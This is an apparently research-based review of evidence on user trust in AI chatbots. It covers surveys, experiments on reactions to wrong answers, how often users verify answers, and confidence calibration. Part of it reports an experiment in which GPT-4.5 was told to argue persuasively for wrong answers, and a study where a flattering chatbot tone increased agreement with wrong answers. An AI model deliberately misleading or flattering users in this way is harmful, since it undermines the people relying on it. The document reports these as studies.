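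*Domain expertise still wanted* reports on a February 2026 survey of almost 900 developers, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI. It found that 64% used AI to learn, compared with 44% the year before. When asked about barriers to learning with AI, 38% of daily AI users and 47% of weekly users named a lack of trust in the results, yet they were already using AI regularly. Some of Pew's non-users may likewise have named a real annoyance that isn't what keeps them away.

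None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Regular visitors to a site where humans answer questions may be unusually critical of AI's answers, and the programmers who like AI most may have left the site to use AI instead. There was a similar pattern in a separate 2025 survey of programmers who use Solidity, a language for blockchain software, where 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output.

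Some researchers measure trust by counting how often programmers accept AI-written code, but *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) rejects this measure. In the Stack Overflow surveys, a large group of respondents use AI tools but distrust them, and treating use as trust would wrongly count them as trusting.

### Health information that users find helpful

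Health questions are riskier for most people than programming questions, and the answers are harder to test. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as working out what is causing their symptoms or understanding lab results. Of these users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% find it somewhat helpful, leaving 5% who find it unhelpful.

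Pew reported in April 2026 that people who use chatbots for health information are more likely to call them convenient than accurate, so the 95% figure isn't necessarily the share who consider the information accurate. The reasons people gave in June fit with this. Getting information quickly was cited by 28% of adults, or about four in five health users, and low cost by 22% of adults, or nearly two in three health users.

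An answer can also be helpful without being definitive, for example by explaining a term on a lab report or suggesting questions for a doctor. People may also find a wrong answer helpful if they never learn that it was wrong. People who tried a chatbot once and found it useless may no longer count as users, which would raise the 95% figure.

Attitudes to AI are strongly related to use. Among people who are more excited than concerned about AI's growing role, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. This is one of the largest gaps in any of the surveys. Concern may well keep some people from using chatbots, but Pew asked about AI in general, so the concern could be about jobs or privacy as much as wrong diagnoses. People may also become more excited about AI after a chatbot helps them.

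Privacy is a more common reason than accuracy for not using chatbots, but some people with privacy concerns use them anyway. Among people who use chatbots for health, 26% are not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with them. They may ask general questions and leave out the details, which would be another case of people limiting how they use chatbots instead of giving them up.

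### Understanding, risk and bias

Researchers who study technology adoption often ask people how useful and how risky a technology seems, then calculate how well the answers predict whether they intend to use it. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) took a similar approach with 115 University of Edinburgh students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, but they predicted trust instead of intention to use.

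Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the others. Students who said they understood how language models work gave it 3.06, compared with 3.35 for those who didn't or weren't sure.

Bouyzourn and Birch then estimated the two effects together, along with familiarity with language models. Frequent use roughly tripled the odds of a higher trust rating (coefficient 1.14, standard error 0.38). Understanding cut the odds by about 60% (coefficient −0.90, standard error 0.45). The second estimate is very imprecise because there were so few students. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from a 2% cut to an 83% cut.

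The result fits the idea that people who know more about language models are more wary of them, but the students rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it. Someone can also understand how a model works without knowing how often it is wrong. Most importantly, lower trust needn't mean less use, as the developers show.

The students' trust also depended on the task. It was highest for coding and summarising, and among the lowest for producing citations, which ChatGPT is known for inventing. One postgraduate said they had lost trust in ChatGPT for complex work after looking up references and finding they didn't exist, but still trusted it with basic tasks like correcting grammar.

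Trust in ChatGPT's citations was also the best predictor of overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A simpler explanation is that only the most trusting students trust the citations, which would make trust in citations a good predictor even if students checked every reference before accepting it.

There is much less evidence on bias. It could plausibly affect use differently from factual errors, because a slant is harder to check than a single fact. Someone who worries about invented dates can keep using a chatbot and check the dates, while a person concerned about political slant might stop asking it about politics but still use it for recipes and code.

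Whether people actually behave this way is unclear. Pew's list of reasons for not using chatbots didn't include bias, and Stack Overflow's questions about trust concerned the accuracy of output or its use at work. Among the students Bouyzourn and Birch studied, views of ChatGPT's ethical risk and expertise were the two strongest predictors of overall trust. But ethical concerns include privacy and academic misuse as well as bias, and the study again predicted trust rather than use. Few of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed brought up bias, but the sample didn't include people who avoided Claude because of it.

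### Why these surveys can't show that awareness causes hesitation

Nearly all of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered only once. Such a survey can show that wary people use chatbots less, but not that their wariness is the reason.

In YouGov's poll of Britons who look up facts with AI, daily users were more likely than the others to say they often run into hallucinations. It is far more likely that people who use chatbots more see more errors than that noticing errors makes people use chatbots more. This effect could easily hide one in the opposite direction, so a survey might find no link between awareness and use even if awareness put many people off.

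Age can also make distrust look like the reason people don't use chatbots. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over don't use them, according to Pew Research Center. If older people also distrusted chatbots more, distrust and non-use would go together even if most older non-users had simply retired and had no work to use a chatbot for. Researchers can compare people of the same age, but they can't do this for every difference between users and non-users. Trust also varies by country. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. Differences in what these developers know about errors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

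Asking people for their reasons avoids some of these problems, but people don't always know why they do things. Someone who never got round to trying ChatGPT may prefer to say they don't trust it. Pew gave people five reasons to choose from, which made it easy to pick one that sounded sensible.

Following the same people over time would help show whether distrust keeps people from using chatbots. If people who distrust chatbots' accuracy in January are less likely to have started using one by December than more trusting people of the same age, job and level of interest, then distrust probably discourages use. A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could tell half of a group how often a chatbot gets things wrong, tell the other half nothing about errors, and record how much each half used it over the next few months. They would need to record actual use, because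 people who have just read about a chatbot's mistakes may say they will use it less but carry on as before.

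## What happens to trust after a person sees a wrong answer?

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people tend to stop relying on a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In experiments with language models, people do trust a model less once someone shows them its answers were wrong, but many keep following it. Errors that nobody points out have little effect.

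### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people and a statistical model predict how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. First, some people saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

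People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who compared its forecasts with a human's and saw the model do better, as most did. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

People were more forgiving of a human's mistakes than of the model's. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use the model even though it was the better forecaster.

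Chatbot users differ from Dietvorst's participants in three ways. The participants learned the true result after every practice forecast, whereas chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. The participants also had to choose one forecaster for the whole task, while a chatbot user can accept one answer and ignore the next. And the participants could always make their own forecast, but people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

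Even with older systems, seeing results didn't always lower trust. In the prediction tasks of *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally rose as people watched an AI system perform well. When people trusted the system and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped in the next task.

### What users say hallucinations did to their trust

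Ryser and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how hallucinations had affected their trust, and 49% said it was unchanged, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Of the 192 respondents, 94% lived in Germany or Switzerland, and all but five had used language models. Among the users, 82% were familiar with hallucinations and 68% had experienced them.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their trust rather than losing it across the board. That is a generous reading of a survey in which about half of users lost some trust and nearly a third lost a lot. The 49% whose trust did not fall can't all have seen errors and dismissed them. Some had never knowingly encountered a hallucination, and others had little trust to lose, like the person who was "very skeptical from the beginning".

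Eleven percent of respondents said they deliberately trust ChatGPT less when more is at stake, which Ryser and colleagues call "trust according to relevance". One respondent relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. This approach limits the damage from errors, but the stakes of a question don't indicate how likely an error is. A chatbot may be very accurate about the side effects of a common medicine but very unreliable on a trivial question about an obscure television programme.

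Lower trust didn't always mean less use. One person went back to Googling, while another had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

The respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey through a university, LinkedIn or email, and they recalled reactions that may have been months old. A few probably lost trust during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Learning about hallucinations can evidently weaken someone's trust immediately, but nobody checked whether the effect on this person lasted.

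### Following an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded what people did instead of asking them to remember it. In each of four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother.

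They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for, true or false. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the person, and the main measure was how many people switched to its answer.

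The first two experiments used a fifth question that people were unsure about, with average confidence just over 20%. The adviser was right about half the time on this question, so switching to its answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser's answer was therefore always wrong, and everyone who switched to it was overrelying on the adviser.

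The table shows the percentage who switched. "Told" means that people learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure, told | Unsure, not told | Sure and correct, told | Sure and correct, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

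When students didn't learn the right answers, seeing four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on how often they followed the adviser. Unsure students followed the always-wrong adviser as often as the always-right one. Students who were sure followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All the students in the first two experiments had read that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

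Students relied much less on a bad adviser after learning the right answers, but 61% of the unsure students still followed an adviser that had just been wrong all four times. After four wrong answers, someone who started with no idea how accurate the adviser was should have expected it to be right about one time in six. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of these students would have switched anyway because they were nearly guessing, so the adviser's influence was smaller than 61% suggests.

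Being confident in their own answers protected people from wrong advice more than a warning did. When students had seen the always-wrong adviser's mistakes, only 21% gave up an answer they were sure of. Across all the experiments, the more confident people were at the start, the less often the adviser changed their minds.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained", but the third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. Among students who were sure of their answer, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of those who had learned this and 38% of those who hadn't. The extra trust was deserved, but it led more people to give up a correct answer when the adviser made a mistake.

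The adviser's arguments mattered as well as its record. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, instead of having a conversation. On the fifth question, hints changed 17% of answers, while conversations changed 42%. With feedback, students still followed hints from a good source more often than hints from a bad one (25% against 6%), so they could learn that a source was unreliable without talking to it. But a fluent explanation seems to restore some of the reliance that a source loses through a bad record.

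These experiments probably exaggerate how far an ordinary chatbot would mislead people. The model was trying to persuade the students, whereas most hallucinations are accidental. The students earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations. On the other hand, few chatbot users are reliably told within seconds whether each answer was right, so the results in the columns without feedback are closer to everyday life.

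### Do people forgive humans more easily?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 people who received advice learned the right answers, and their advisers had been right either every time or half the time.

On the first question where people disagreed with their adviser, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%. After four questions, people relied less on a GPT-5 adviser that had been right only half the time. The share it persuaded fell from 74% on the first question to 55% on the last, while the share persuaded by human advisers with the same record hardly changed, from 50% to 45%. Errors therefore seem to have reduced reliance on GPT-5 more than reliance on humans, as algorithm aversion would predict. But GPT-5 started so far ahead that it still persuaded at least as many people as the human advisers did.

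A perfect record helped only GPT-5, which persuaded 90% of people on the last question. Human advisers with a perfect record persuaded 51%. This may be because the humans explained poorly even when arguing for the right answer. They often knew no more than the person they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they argued for a true answer, they still made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

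A doctor or physicist might have done much better than these advisers. Jones and colleagues didn't tell people whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so the gap probably has more to do with the quality of the arguments than with what people think of machines.

### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in real life. The always-wrong adviser scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Yet 61% had just followed the always-wrong adviser. Some may have lowered their rating only after seeing the result of the last question, but most already had plenty of reason to distrust the adviser.

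Similarly, when students weren't told the answers, they correctly judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally often.

Ryser and colleagues' survey therefore can't show that half of ChatGPT users rely on it less. People who say that a hallucination damaged their trust may be telling the truth and still accept the next answer, especially if they have no better idea themselves. Accepting it can be reasonable, because a source that is right 60% of the time deserves little trust but is still more accurate than a coin toss. Following a source that has been wrong every time is much harder to defend.

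Students were also bad at working out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because a source that is trying to mislead you may be most convincing when it is wrong.

### How quickly trust falls and recovers

Finding out about an error can affect people's trust for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. People saw the system's answer and confidence score, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right or wrong, and then learned which it was.

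One group in a betting experiment saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores after ten normal questions. More than 25 questions later, they were still betting 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such errors. The effect of a single such error was too small to distinguish from chance. People were betting on their own judgement of each answer, so the lower bets may mean the group had stopped believing the confidence scores, not that they thought the system was usually wrong.

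Other people barely react to a single result. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten questions in each of three tasks, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, people saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

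Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers calculated the correct change using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence, and what most people had said beforehand about how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data behind that average and found that people left their estimate unchanged 67% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it by about the right amount on average. People were more likely to change their estimate after a surprising result, so an error should have the most effect on someone who expected the AI to be right. In some of the cases where the estimate stayed the same, people may have changed their minds slightly but not bothered to report it.

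People also carried their trust from one task to the next. When their estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it started three to four points higher in the next. So someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar would tend to start the picture questions with too little trust, although the AI was very good at those. Chatbot users may make the same mistake, because they see its strengths and weaknesses in the same window.

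Correcting an error may also make it seem more significant. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who corrected a system's obvious errors judged the change in its accuracy more negatively than people who only marked its output right or wrong. The researchers suspect that spending time on errors makes them easier to remember.

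### Trust over days, months and years

Few studies follow the same users for long. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* followed 71 computer science students through a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a code-writing tool, and then a ten-day project using it. About half had never used Copilot before. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen, although the instructor had deliberately shown them some of Copilot's mistakes. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall.

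The students' reasons suggest that they adjusted their trust according to whether the code they saw was correct. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they discover many errors of the kind that a person asking about history or nutrition would miss. Even so, average trust was slightly higher at the end of the project than at the start.

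Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people saw AI as more reliable over three rounds of a survey, but the rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so they can't all have included the same people. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues used software to classify 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Trust was slightly more common than distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Those shifts could reflect better models or different people posting. The ten-point fall in developers' trust between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys could also reflect a change in who responded.

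### Errors that nobody discovers

A wrong answer that a user never discovers looks like a right one. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user catches a quarter of the errors, she will see 5 errors in every 100 answers, and the chatbot will seem to be right 95% of the time. Using it more will make her surer of this impression but won't correct it.

If a share *a* of a chatbot's answers are right and the user discovers a share *d* of the wrong ones, the chatbot appears to be right 1 − *d*(1 − *a*) of the time. If its accuracy fell to 70% but its errors became so convincing that the user caught only a tenth of them, it would appear to be right 97% of the time, and her trust would rise despite the drop in accuracy.

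People can't always rely on their own knowledge to spot a chatbot's errors. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When a chatbot contradicts something a person feels sure of, the person may well be mistaken.

People can also reject a false answer without concluding that its source is unreliable. In the second experiment, where students never learned the right answers, they disagreed with the adviser on some early questions they felt confident about. They went with the always-right adviser's answer in 83% of these disagreements and the always-wrong adviser's in 53%, so they rejected many false answers. But on a later question they were unsure about, they followed the two advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to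 decide that the adviser was bad.

Outside the laboratory, people may learn that an answer was wrong only much later, or never. The effects of bad career advice can take years to appear, and by then they are hard to separate from those of other causes. A voter who gets a false registration deadline from a chatbot, but registers before the real one anyway, never learns of the error and may trust the chatbot a little more at the next election.

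## Do people check the answers they receive?

Most people who use AI seem to check some of its answers and accept the rest. It is harder to say how many they check, because some surveys measure whether people have ever skipped a check, others measure how often they click on links, and people may not remember either very well. The few studies that record what people do suggest that checking depends a lot on the person and less on whether the answer is wrong.

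### What employees say

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The question was much broader than whether employees accept whatever AI tells them, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of them do.

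Gillespie and colleagues asked people how often at work they had "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often, so 66% gave an answer other than never. An employee who used AI once every working day and evaluated 99% of the answers would still have a 92% chance of failing to evaluate at least one within a year.

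The employees were also thinking of AI tools other than chatbots. Among those who use AI at work, 45% use voice assistants such as Siri and 31% use image, video or audio generators. Someone who asked for ten possible names for a meeting and picked one could truthfully say they had relied on AI output without evaluating the information.

A separate set of questions gives a better idea of people's habits. It asked about five kinds of critical engagement, such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it. On average, only about half of employees said they did these things most of the time or always. 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but the survey doesn't show how many of those mistakes a check would have prevented.

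Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to regularly engage critically with AI (53% against 40%). Both can be true because the same person can be careful with some tasks and careless with others. Someone who has learned to use AI may, for example, check a contract closely but send an email without checking it.

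The share of employees who have skipped checking AI output also varies by country. It is 78% in China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) and 51% in New Zealand (University of Melbourne and KPMG summary for New Zealand). Employees in emerging economies use AI at work more often, so part of the difference may come from having had more chances to skip a check.

### Clicking on sources

The Reuters Institute asked people in six countries how often they click on the links in AI search answers. Of those who had seen such an answer in the past week, 33% said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Younger people were more likely to say they click.

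Clicking a link doesn't necessarily mean checking the answer, since people also click to read more about something they already believe. People can also check an answer without clicking its links, for example by running another search or asking a colleague, so the 28% who rarely or never click aren't all accepting answers without checking them.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* gives a much lower figure, but it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who don't use chatbots for news. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news source, and only 9% use chatbots for news at all. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that around 44% of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

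In the same report, the figures are 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, again as shares of everyone. These are higher largely because far more people get news that way, so they don't show that chatbot users are less inclined to look at sources. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than people coming from search or social media to say they do it to verify the news or find out about the source. Their most common reason is still wanting more detail, at 51%, compared with about 60% for the other groups.

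These findings all come from people's own accounts of what they do. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 12 undergraduates. The students read answers from nine chatbots to questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged how accurate the answers were. Nobody told them to look at the references. The rates of clicking on references and of hovering over them to see a preview were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

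These rates may be low for people whose task was to judge accuracy, depending on whether they are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking on 12% of them would mean about one click per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. But if the students clicked on a reference in only 12% of answers, they judged the other 88% without opening a source. The sample of 12 students is also too small to give precise rates.

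### Health advice

Many people told the Reuters Institute that they verify AI answers about health, but a small survey found much less checking. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people on the recruitment site Prolific, of whom 63 had got health information from a chatbot. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked it, while 30 had followed the advice.

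Of the 63 people, 12 cross-checked and 30 followed the advice, so at least 18 followed it without cross-checking and at least 21 did neither. Those who did neither may have just been curious, or may have doubted the answer and dropped it, and so had little reason to check. Yun and Bickmore found that people cross-checked chatbots' advice less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and also followed it less often. A low rate of checking can therefore go together with a low rate of reliance.

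The sample is too small to estimate precisely how common cross-checking is. Of the 63 people, 12 cross-checked, so the true rate among similar people could plausibly be between 11% and 30%.

### Questioning the chatbot

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 cases from real conversations where a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. In 28.7% of them, the user either asked for support, with a question like "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

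This doesn't mean that people check 28.7% of answers. The logs don't record clicks on sources or searches outside the conversation, so someone who looked up an answer, found it was right and moved on would count as accepting it. On the other hand, asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same system, which is weak verification. The last answer in each conversation isn't counted, because nobody replied to it. And users had chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, perhaps because they had caught the chatbot making a mistake.

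Users may also have had few links to click. Biswas and Lin used software that detected appeals to research, reports, experts or some other authority in nearly a third of the answers. Only 1.33% of all the answers contained a written web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported.

Users questioned the chatbot far more in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. That makes sense, because a programmer soon notices when suggested code doesn't run, while a rewritten paragraph may contain no facts to dispute.

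### Some people always check, and others never do

Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether people check the answers that most need checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

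On any one question, 62–64% of participants opened another source to look beyond the answer they were given, while about 28% never did so on any question. Most people were consistent across the six questions, with 82 opening ordinary websites for all of them, 63 for none and 54 for some.

Participants' accounts of their checking didn't match what they had done. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, for example when an answer sounded wrong. Only 33 said they always checked, although 82 had opened a website every time. People therefore don't always exaggerate how much they check, but they may overestimate how carefully they choose what to check.

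Getting a wrong answer from the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary website if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this did not lead them to check more of the wrong answers.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the six questions, though they treat it as something participants already had. By then, people who had checked the answers had caught the chatbot making mistakes, which may have lowered their trust. So trust may have reduced checking, checking may have reduced trust, or both.

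The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone, giving half of the participants a warm version that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" The warm tone had no detectable effect on how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. The data are compatible with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to an almost fourfold one. If the effect is real, it came from how people weighed the evidence rather than from whether they looked for any.

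Surprisingly, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This is largely because Yazan and colleagues chose questions that confuse chatbots and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but a Wikipedia page also ranks Venezuela higher, so someone who checked there would have become more confident in the wrong answer. A search would probably be more useful for most everyday questions.

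People who made more use of other AI tools answered more questions correctly, and the researchers suggest consulting such tools to verify answers. But in their analysis, people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who consult a second chatbot may be better at such questions anyway.

The chatbot's answers also included working links to sources, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. Many studies measure checking by counting clicks on a chatbot's own links, a method that would have missed nearly all the checking here.

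The experiment probably overstates how much people check in everyday life. Every answer had a search button beside it, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most of the people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

### When a check is worth making

People can't check every answer they receive. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Biswas and Lin point to research that treats searching for evidence as a choice that people weigh against the time and effort it takes.

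Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. A check costs *c*, mostly in time, and has a chance *d* of catching an error if there is one. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* and still suffers from the errors that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

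(1 − *p*) × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a two-minute check catches 80% of its errors. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the check costs $1. It saves an average of 40 cents if a mistake would cost $10, so it isn't worth making, but it saves an average of $40 if a mistake would cost $1,000. The check breaks even when a mistake would cost $25. Mistakes on many everyday questions would cost less than that, while a lawyer who files a citation that a chatbot invented stands to lose far more.

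By this standard, participants in the experiment on warmth who never checked gave up very little. A correct answer earned 10 pence and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check was worth only 5 pence on average, or about 14 seconds of work at the £12.50 an hour they were paid. Those who checked every answer must have had other reasons, such as curiosity or wanting to do the task properly.

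Using an answer without checking it is not necessarily overreliance, because the answer may be right. Even someone who accepts a wrong answer may have made a sensible decision, for example if checking would have cost $1 and saved 40 cents on average. The 66% of employees who have skipped an evaluation include people making sensible decisions and people taking serious risks, and the survey can't separate them.

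The formula assumes that checks never do harm, but a check can lead someone to abandon a right answer. Because most answers are right, even a small risk of this matters. If a check led the user to reject 5% of right answers, and each rejection did as much harm as acting on a wrong answer, checking would leave the user worse off on average, whatever the stakes. Rejecting a right answer usually does less harm than that, since the user can often look again. But checks do sometimes mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

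A bigger practical problem is that users don't know *p*, and undiscovered errors make it seem higher than it is. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. She will think an answer is worth checking only if a mistake would cost more than $25, when the real threshold is $6.25. She will skip the checks between those two amounts, and so discover even fewer of the errors that could have corrected her estimate.

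### Why better models can let more errors through

As models become more accurate, a check is less likely to find an error, so a sensible user will check less often. The remaining errors are then more likely to go unnoticed. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers if each mistake would cost $100 and a check still costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. The total cost includes checks and mistakes.

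| Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers | Average saving per check, before its cost | Worth checking? | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | $4.00 | Yes | 10 | $2,000 |
| 98% | 20 | $1.60 | Yes | 4 | $1,400 |
| 99% | 10 | $0.80 | No | 10 | $1,000 |

When accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, the number of wrong answers halves, but the user acts on 10 of them instead of 4. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 20% to 100%. The user is still $400 better off because she no longer spends $1,000 on checks.

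These results are calculated, not observed in people using improving models. Real users won't all stop checking at the same point, so the change would be more gradual, and people who check out of habit might never stop. Users might also give better models more important work, which would raise *L* and make checks worthwhile again. But if better models mainly eliminate obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to catch. A check that caught only 40% of errors would already not be worth making at 98% accuracy.

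The savings also depend on who pays for the mistakes. If the user in the table is preparing documents for clients who bear the losses, the move from 98% to 99% accuracy saves her $1,000 on checking but raises their losses from $400 to $1,000.

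## Can people tell correct answers from wrong ones?

People can't check every answer, so knowing that some are wrong helps most if they can tell which ones to doubt. They can barely do this on questions outside their own knowledge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

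### Two ways to score confidence

Suppose a reader rates how likely each of ten answers is to be right. She rates five answers at 90%, and four of them are right. She rates the other five at 70%, and two are right.

She rated the first five answers at 90%, but 80% were right, so those ratings were 10 points too high. She rated the other five at 70%, but only 40% were right, so those were 30 points too high. The average gap is 20 points, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.20. The error would be zero if 90% of the answers she rated at 90% were right, and 70% of those she rated at 70%.

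The other measure is whether she rates right answers higher than wrong ones. Pairing each of her six right answers with each of her four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the other 10 are ties. If a tie counts as half, she scores 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Statisticians call this score the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right answers she would accept against the share of wrong answers she would accept as she lowers the rating she requires. Guessing would give an expected score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0.

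If she lowered her confidence ratings of 90 to 80 and her ratings of 70 to 40, her calibration error would fall to zero. Her area under the curve would still be 0.71, because the ratings would rank the answers in the same order.

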